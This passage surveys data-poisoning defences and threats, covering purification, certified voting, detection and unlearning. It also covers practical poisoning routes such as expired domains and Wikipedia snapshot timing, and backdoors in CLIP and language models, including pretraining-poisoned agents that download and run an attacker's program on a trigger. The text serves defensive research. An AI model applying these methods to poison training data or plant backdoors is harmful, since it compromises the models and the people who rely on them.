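The victim can also process every training image to remove the attacker's small changes, without first identifying the poisons. No image is discarded, so the third score is zero, but every image changes slightly. PureGen uses a generative model that has learned what natural images look like to move each training image through hundreds of small random steps towards more natural images, until the perturbation is gone.

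Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, replaced these steps with a single pass through a compressing network, which they report is more than 50 times faster. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns a CIFAR-10 picture into an 8 by 8 grid, with a list of 256 numbers at each position.
2. The purifier replaces each list with the most similar of 512 stored lists, called the codebook.
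3. A decoder rebuilds the picture from the 64 chosen entries.

Choosing one of 512 entries takes 9 bits, so the whole picture needs 576 bits, compared with 24,576 for its colour values. This compression removes most faint patterns. Blurred images lower the classifier's accuracy, so a second network is trained to tell rebuilt pictures from real ones, which pushes the decoder to produce sharp images. The victim trains the purifier on the poisoned dataset, 99% of which is clean.

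Branch and colleagues compared it with other defences on ResNet-18. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the clean accuracy:

| Defence | Gradient matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 94.84% | 43.95% / 94.89% | 46% / 89.84% |
| EPIC | 10% / 85.14% | 27.31% / 82.20% | 42% / 81.95% |
| JPEG compression | 0% / 90.00% | 1.78% / 92.94% | 0% / 90.40% |
| PureGen, diffusion model | 0% / 90.93% | 1.64% / 90.99% | 0% / 91.53% |
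| PureGen, energy-based model | 1% / 92.98% | 1.39% / 92.92% | 0% / 87.52% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% / 92.80% | 1.64% / 94.61% | 0% / 91.43% |

Ordinary JPEG compression stops these attacks about as well as the generative models, but PureVQ-GAN's clean accuracy is 1 to 3 points higher. Branch and colleagues also purify the images at test time, which can remove the Narcissus trigger before the classifier receives it, so the table does not show whether the network learned the backdoor.

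Against EPIC, Bullseye Polytope had a 42% success rate here but 15% or less in the CIFAR-10 tests by Han and colleagues. A defence's score therefore depends on the test set-up as much as an attack's does, so comparisons are safest between results from the same paper.

### Changing how the victim trains

The victim can also keep the data as it is and limit how much a few images can influence the network. In differentially private training, the victim shortens any image's gradient $g_i$ that is longer than a limit $C$ and adds random noise to the sum over a batch of $B$ images:

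$$\bar g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|/C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

This defence should work especially well against Sleeper Agent, because that attack picks base images with large gradients. Souri and colleagues found that it cut the attack's success rate to 13.14%, the lowest among the six defences they tested. However, clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 70%, which means about 2,200 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images. A victim would not normally accept that loss to block a backdoor that may not exist.

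Strong data augmentation lowers accuracy much less. With mixup, the victim trains on weighted averages of two pictures and of their labels, which dilutes the perturbations. Sleeper Agent succeeded 69.75% of the time against mixup, compared with 85.27% without it, and the victim's accuracy was 91.32%. The drop in success is about 1.3 standard errors, so mixup may not have helped. STRIP, which acts after training, overlays other pictures on each input and rejects the input if the prediction stays unusually certain. Sleeper Agent succeeded 62.68% of the time against STRIP.

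### Certified defences

The defences described so far have been tested but offer no guarantee. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction. The usual method is to split the training set into separate parts, train one network on each and combine their predictions by vote. An added or removed image affects only one part, so it can change only one vote.

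Suppose 50 networks each train on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and 31 of them classify a photograph as a frog, 11 as a plane and 8 as something else. In the worst case, each added poison turns one frog vote into a plane vote and reduces the lead of 20 by two. After nine poisons the vote is at least 22 to 20 and the prediction is still "frog". Ten could produce a tie. In general, with $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the prediction is safe against $r$ poisons if

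$$r < \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}$$

The proof covers every possible attack, including ones not yet invented. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a large enough lead for a given $r$.

On CIFAR-10, the certified budgets are very small. When Levine and Feizi introduced this scheme in 2020, they could certify at least half of the test images against nine inserted poisons, compared with more than 500 on MNIST. Certifying an image against the usual budget of 500 poisons requires a lead of more than 1,000 votes, and therefore more than 1,000 networks, each trained on fewer than 50 images. Networks trained on so few CIFAR-10 images make many mistakes, so the leading class rarely wins by that many votes.

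Two papers from 2026 try to get stronger guarantees from the vote. The simple count assumes that a single poison is enough to flip any network. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each network can withstand. If every network in the frog example withstood two, the attacker would need three changed labels to flip each vote, and so 30 instead of 10 to force a tie. When the networks are robust, splitting the training data into a few large parts gives stronger guarantees than splitting it into many small ones. The exact calculation covers only changed labels and applies to very wide networks, so it does not certify a ResNet-18 against clean-label poisons.

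*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) trains each network on a random sample of the data and can add random noise to the images. Noise helps against clean-label poisons because it makes a slightly altered picture hard to distinguish from the original. In the paper's MNIST tests, accuracy without an attack was always higher when no noise was added. On CIFAR-10, the method trains 1,000 networks, and each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

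### Detection with a proof

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* gives a different kind of guarantee, about detecting an attack. The victim needs a trusted clean dataset to train one network, and trains another on the suspect data. For a test image paired with each possible label, the victim computes a p-value under each network that measures how typical the pair is. Each network's prediction set contains the labels with p-values above a threshold of 0.15. If the two sets have no label in common, the test raises an alarm.

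For the frog photograph, suppose the clean network gives "frog" 0.60 and "plane" 0.02, while the poisoned one gives 0.04 and 0.70. The sets are {frog} and {plane}, so the test raises an alarm. If the two datasets were independent and neither was poisoned, the theory limits the chance of this happening to

$$1 - (1 - 0.15)^2 \approx 28\%$$

The theorem is then that an effective attack is always detectable. This follows largely from the paper's definition of "effective", which requires the attacker's class to be the only label in the poisoned network's set and absent from the clean network's set, so the two sets cannot overlap. The proof does not cover an attack where the poisoned network gives "frog" 0.20 and "plane" 0.50. That network would still predict "plane", but both sets would contain "frog", so the test would not detect the attack.

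The experiment used Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 with 1.1% of the images poisoned and 100 pairs of clean and poisoned networks. The attack succeeded in 35% of trials. The test missed 9% of the poisoned cases and raised false alarms in 3% of clean ones, far below the theoretical limit. The paper concludes that the test reduces attack success to 3.5%, although 9% of 35% is 3.15%. The method needs a clean dataset, which limits its use, because a victim with enough trusted data to train an accurate network could use that network instead. The test is most useful for checking whether an outsider has tampered with a dataset since it was last known to be clean.

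### Unlearning known poisons

If the victim discovers the poisons only after training, deleting them and retraining from scratch removes their effect but takes as much computation as the original training. Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect with a small fraction of that computation by adjusting the trained network.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on a ResNet-18. They used 750 Witches' Brew poisons with $\varepsilon = 16$, gave each method the complete list of poisons and allowed it up to 10% of the original training compute. The attack had worked on about 30% of the 100 targets, so the researchers could judge whether unlearning helped only on those.

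No method made the network behave like a retrained one. Continuing to train on the clean images kept accuracy high but left most of the attack in place. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the poisons, undid part of the attack but lowered accuracy by well over 10 points. Two of the methods did better against an availability attack with 1,250 unbounded poisons, which had lowered accuracy to 69.62%. Ten epochs of further training on the clean images raised accuracy to 86.69%, close to the 89.24% of a retrained network. SCRUB, which trains the network to keep its original outputs on the clean images and depart from them on the poisons, reached 84.15%. Two methods that change only the last layers left accuracy lower than before, and gradient ascent reduced it to 10%, the level of random guessing.

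Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisons move the weights much further than ordinary images do, so undoing their effect takes more steps. They also move the weights in directions where the clean images' gradients have almost no component, so training on clean images does not reverse the shift. The evidence comes from linear models, mostly ones built on a ResNet-18's features, so the explanation is less certain for the full network.

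Pawelczyk and colleagues also showed that the usual test of unlearning can miss a failure. Researchers often test unlearning by trying to guess from the loss whether an image was in the training set, and by that test most methods looked successful on these networks. The team then added random noise to 750 images, recorded it, and measured how strongly the network's gradients still correlated with it. Full removal would give a score of zero. The average score had a magnitude of 0.35 before unlearning and 0.23 after one of the methods, so about two thirds of the trace remained.

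*MUBox* (2025) found that results on ResNet-18 varied widely with the type and settings of poisoning. It reports an attack success rate of about 10% even for networks retrained without the poisons, because its triggered test images include images from the attacker's target class, which the network classifies correctly. A defence that reaches 10% by this measure has removed the backdoor completely.

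A real victim would rarely have the full list of poisons. Schoepf and Foster (2024) studied this case in *Potion* and point out that even retraining fails, because the poisons the victim missed put the trigger back. With an attack such as Checkerboard, one missed poison may be enough to do this. Their method weakens the weights that matter most for the known poisons. Its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, against 5.68% for SSD, the earlier method it builds on. But SSD was among the eight methods that failed against Witches' Brew, so success against triggers does not carry over to targeted attacks.

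### Attacks adapted to the defence

Most scores in this section come from attacks whose designers had never considered the defence being tested. This is a weak test, because an attacker can read about a published defence and design poisons to evade it. The attacker has to guess which defence the victim will use, since the poisons must be finished before training starts, but a few filters are so well known that the guess is easy.

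*Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) adapted a backdoor to activation clustering by making the features of poisons and clean images overlap. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) designed two attacks against filters that look for a separate group of poisons in feature space, and compared them with six older attacks, with 150 poisons each by default. Witches' Brew is a further case, because Geiping and colleagues built the victim's random crops and flips into the attack. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

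| Defence | Measure | Not adapted | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, DenseNet | success after filtering and retraining | 1.7% | 76.4% |
| Activation clustering, VGG | success after filtering and retraining | 1.9% | 96.2% |
| Spectral signatures, ResNet-20 | share of poisons removed | 53.8–98.0% | 10.0–13.3% |
| Random crops and flips, ResNet-18 | success | 32.5% | 91.25% |

Adapting the attack to the defence made it much more successful in every row. The evidence is strongest for spectral signatures and for crops and flips, where the attacker changes only the data. In the 2019 experiments, the attacker also influenced how the network trained, which someone who only supplies images cannot do. In the Checkerboard results, a coarser pattern and more poisons likewise restored much of the success that blurring had removed.

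A defence can fail a slightly harder test even when the attacks are not adapted to it. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* applied several ordinary attacks to the same dataset, and every defence it tested failed in some way. Spectral signatures was the best of these defences on CIFAR-10 but failed on a dataset of German traffic signs.

The newest defences have not been tested against adapted attacks in their own papers. Branch and colleagues write that attackers "cannot bypass" the codebook in PureVQ-GAN, but they tested it only against existing attacks. An attacker could train a similar purifier and pass the poisons through it at every optimisation step, as Witches' Brew does with crops and flips. Choosing the nearest codebook entry blocks the gradient, but training such a purifier already requires a way around this.

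Han and colleagues discuss three ways to attack SAGE. An attacker could make the poisons less similar to the verified poisons or more similar to the verified clean images, but would not know which images the defender will verify. The attacker could also make the poisons very different from one another, which does not require that knowledge. Two verified examples would then reveal little about the rest, though each poison might be less effective. Han and colleagues leave measuring this trade-off to future work.

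## Whether results on CIFAR-10 carry over to larger systems

The step from results on CIFAR-10 to a danger for real systems rests on three premises:

1. An attacker can alter enough of a real training set.
2. The poisons still work when the victim trains in a way the attacker does not know.
3. The success rate does not shrink as datasets and models grow.

### How much of the data an attacker can reach

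CIFAR-10 experiments assume a budget for the attacker, usually 500 images, which is a tenth of one class. To find out how realistic this is, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten class names and counted which websites supplied the first 100 results. The most common site supplied between 5 results (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog"), and the five most common together supplied 20 to 36. An attacker who controlled the top site would control a tenth of the class only for "dog". Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, altering 10% of one class changes 0.01% of the dataset, which Schwarzschild and colleagues describe as far less than the shares that poisoning research studies.

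The number of websites in a dataset can overstate or understate how many people could poison it. The owner of a large photo site is unlikely to poison the data, but any of the site's users may be able to upload pictures. The count also leaves out attackers who take over a site already included in the dataset.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how cheaply an attacker could poison a very large image dataset. Publishers of such datasets often release only a list of web addresses and captions, and every user downloads the pictures separately. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% (about 40,000) of the 408 million captioned pictures listed in LAION-400M. The researchers bought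 some expired domains, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which many text datasets include. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but the site publishes regular snapshots and processes the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore edit an article just before the snapshot reaches it, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if someone reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, but estimated from past snapshots that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way. They add that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below that.

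Schwarzschild and colleagues use the figure of 0.01% to show how little of the data an attacker could alter, while Carlini and colleagues argue that the same fraction is enough for an attack. They have different victims in mind. In ImageNet, 0.01% is about 130 pictures with labels that people have checked, whereas in LAION-400M it is 40,000 pictures that nobody has looked at. Scepticism about the threat is therefore more justified for curated datasets, and concern is more justified for data scraped from the web.

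Publishers can protect against attackers who buy expired domains by listing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the publishers of six datasets added such hashes. Checking hashes also rejects pictures with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the original file. A user who insists on matching hashes would lose more than 60% of the pictures still available.

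### Training that the attacker cannot see

In the strongest test against an unknown training procedure, Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned copy of ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that MetaPoison had attacked with poisoned CIFAR-10 data. They had made the poisons using a ResNet-18. In five training runs, the attacker's class was the top prediction for the target image once and among the top five every time.

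The poisons influenced a system about which the attacker knew almost nothing, since five top-five placements in a row among 1,000 classes are very unlikely to be chance. The result is weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed, because one success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%, and all five runs used the same target image and the same poisons. The attacker also had generous limits, with a bound of $\varepsilon = 32$ and a budget of 0.1% of ImageNet, about as many images as a whole class contains.

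Witches' Brew transferred poorly from a ResNet-18 to VGG11 in black-box tests on CIFAR-10, which supports the same caution. Another obstacle, which the benchmarks leave out, is that websites resize or re-encode images. This probably explains many of the changed files in Conceptual Captions, and JPEG compression alone stopped gradient matching in the CIFAR-10 tests by Branch and colleagues.

### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

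Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent have both worked on ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. The usual comparison, by share of the dataset, makes the attacker's task look much easier there. Both attacks take all their poisons from the attacker's class in these experiments, however, and an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 pictures:

| Attack | Dataset | Bound ε | Poisons | Share of dataset | Share of attacker's class | Success |
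|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 500 | 1% | 10% | 45% |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 8 | about 650 | 0.05% | about 50% | 80% |
| Sleeper Agent | CIFAR-10 | 16 | 500 | 1% | 10% | 85% |
| Sleeper Agent | ImageNet | 16 | about 650 | 0.05% | about 50% | 44% |

The number of poisons is nearly the same on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although ImageNet is 26 times as large. This supports the concern that the attacks carry over to larger datasets. But 0.05% of ImageNet is half of the pictures in a class, which is much harder for an attacker to supply than the percentage suggests. By the Google Images count, the five most common sites together supply only 20% to 36% of a class.

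Witches' Brew succeeded more often on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, while Sleeper Agent's success rate fell by about half. Witches' Brew may have improved because ImageNet's larger images give the attacker more colour values to adjust, or because the poisons make up so much of their class. For Sleeper Agent, Souri and colleagues retrained the surrogate only twice on ImageNet, instead of four times, and without any retraining the attack succeeded 22% of the time. On MobileNetV2 it succeeded 41% of the time.

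The poisoned ImageNet networks were also less accurate than the clean ones, by 1.9 points on ResNet-18 and 3.3 on MobileNetV2. The attack itself probably did not cause this. The source class and the attacker's class together hold 0.2% of the test images, so misclassifying every image in both would lower accuracy by only 0.2 points. The clean networks may have been trained on a different schedule.

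The computation needed to make poisons no longer prevents attacks on large datasets. Starting from a publicly available network, Geiping and colleagues made poisons for ImageNet in less than four hours on one graphics processor, and estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days. However, Souri and colleagues warn practitioners not to assume that methods developed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet will work on their own data, since real datasets are often noisy and unbalanced.

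### Models that learn from images and captions

Many large vision models no longer train on labelled classes. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from pictures and the captions that accompany them on the web. One network $f$ turns a picture into a list of numbers, another network $g$ does the same for a text, and training makes the two lists similar for a picture and its own caption. To classify a picture $x$, the user writes a short description $t_i$ of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the class with the highest score:

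$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_i \; f(x) \cdot g(t_i)$$

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked contrastive models by adding the target image itself to the training data, with captions that mention the attacker's class. This would be too obvious in a curated dataset, but nobody reviews the captions in datasets this large, so the attacker needs neither correct labels nor a perturbation bound. To plant a backdoor, they added a patch to many different images and captioned them in the same way.

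Poisoning a model trained on pictures and captions presents a new difficulty. Training can fit a false pair by moving the picture's representation towards the caption's, as the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's towards the picture's. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions, because changing one picture's representation is easier than changing all the captions' representations.

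In the later work on expired domains, the attacker could not write the captions. Carlini and colleagues instead looked for existing captions that suited the attack, on domains that would cost $1,000 in total, and replaced the pictures in their own copy of the data:

| Attack | Training pairs | Poisons | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, attacker writes captions | 3 million | 3 | 40% |
| Targeted, attacker writes captions | 15 million | 15 | 20% |
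| Backdoor, attacker writes captions | 3 million | 300 | 50% |
| Targeted, existing captions | about 400 million | 1,000 | 60% |
| Safety filter flags a chosen picture as "not safe for work", existing captions | about 400 million | 1,000 | over 90% |

These budgets are far below the 1% of the data used in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. The evidence is weaker for the largest dataset, because the 60% figure comes from one trained model and ten chosen classes. Success may also fall with scale, since 15 poisons on the larger dataset succeeded half as often as 3 on the smaller one. But with 32 models per rate, that difference is a little under two standard errors, and the two datasets differ in more than size.

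Carlini and Terzis tested more directly how scale affects the backdoor. They measured how similar the model's representations of two patched pictures were, which takes fewer training runs than measuring attack success. With 300 poisons, the effect stayed the same as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. With 75, it stayed the same until the dataset reached a million pairs, then weakened. Larger models were easier to attack. A model with 1 million weights never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time.

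*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* also describes a clean-label backdoor on CLIP, in which the attacker adds the trigger to pictures whose captions already name the attacker's class. This is closer to the attacks on CIFAR-10, but the attacker still doesn't need to hide the trigger from a human inspector.

### Language models and the near-constant count

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed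 in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, and with 100 it did not. The documents average 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoned share was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

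The poisoned share of the training data was about 20 times as high for the 600-million-weight model as for the largest model, but the attack had a similar effect. The same pattern appeared when fine-tuning a finished model, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success of a given number of poisons. If the number of poisons needed stays constant, an attack becomes easier as training sets grow, because the attacker has more places to put the same few documents.

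The attacker's task in these experiments is easier than in the clean-label attacks that make up much of the CIFAR-10 literature. The poisoned documents show the trigger and the wanted output together, much as BadNets pairs a patch with a wrong label, and Turner and colleagues needed only about 75 such images on CIFAR-10. With clean-label attacks, a fixed number of poisons can lose most of its effect in a larger training set, as Schwarzschild and colleagues found for Feature Collision. The finding about language models is therefore not evidence that weak clean-label attacks would work in larger systems. A model trained on unreviewed web text may still be vulnerable to poisoning even though those attacks are weak.

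*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data, because their backdoor produced only gibberish and their largest model was much smaller than the leading ones. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakens a backdoor, and they did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

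Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, answered part of this objection. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the text poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into command-line agents. The trigger was a type of file path that can occur in normal work, and it made the agent issue a command to download and run the attacker's program. The largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the smaller ones. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest reached only 10.5%.

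A count of successes within 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is on any one attempt. If each attempt on every prompt had the same chance $q$ of success, then

$$1 - (1 - q)^{32} = 0.927 \quad \text{gives} \quad q \approx 8\%$$

Prompts surely differ in how easily they set off the backdoor, which would make the average chance higher than this. For an agent that encounters the trigger many times, even 8% is a serious risk.

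The experiment also used much more poisoned text than the 2025 study. At 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, it used 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in 250 documents. The success rate was still above zero at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, but it is unclear how useful so small an amount would be to an attacker. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment shows that larger models are easier to poison but does not test whether the number of poisoned documents required stays constant as the training data grow.

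Lowering a model's overall quality is different again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained small language models with various shares $p$ of corrupted text and measured the relative rise $\Delta$ in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts clean text. The damage roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C p^a$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and the length of training. For a given model, the damage depends on the share, so a fixed number of poisons does less harm in a larger dataset. This fits the CIFAR-10 results on availability attacks, which lose nearly all their effect once a modest part of the data is clean.

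### Looking for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already poisoned a web-scale dataset through expired domains by looking for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. In Conceptual Captions, where they had the original files, one domain with more than ten pictures fitted this pattern. A domain-name trading company had bought it and returned an advertisement for every picture request. In LAION-400M, they compared the original release with downloads from April and August 2022 and found no malicious case, although more than 170 million pictures had changed. As of 2023, they knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset.

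A sceptic can treat this as meaningful evidence, because the method was cheap and had been available for years, yet a search aimed at it found only advertising. A worried reader can reply that the search was narrow. It covered two datasets and one way of getting poisons into them, and it could not detect pictures that an attacker had uploaded to a photo site or owned from the start. For LAION-400M, the researchers counted a picture as changed only if its CLIP representation had moved noticeably, so they could have missed a faint clean-label perturbation of the original.

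A successful backdoor is also hard to notice after training. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, and almost never issued the attacker's command without the trigger. The lack of reported attacks is therefore stronger evidence against crude or frequently used poisons than against a backdoor that someone has planted but not yet used.
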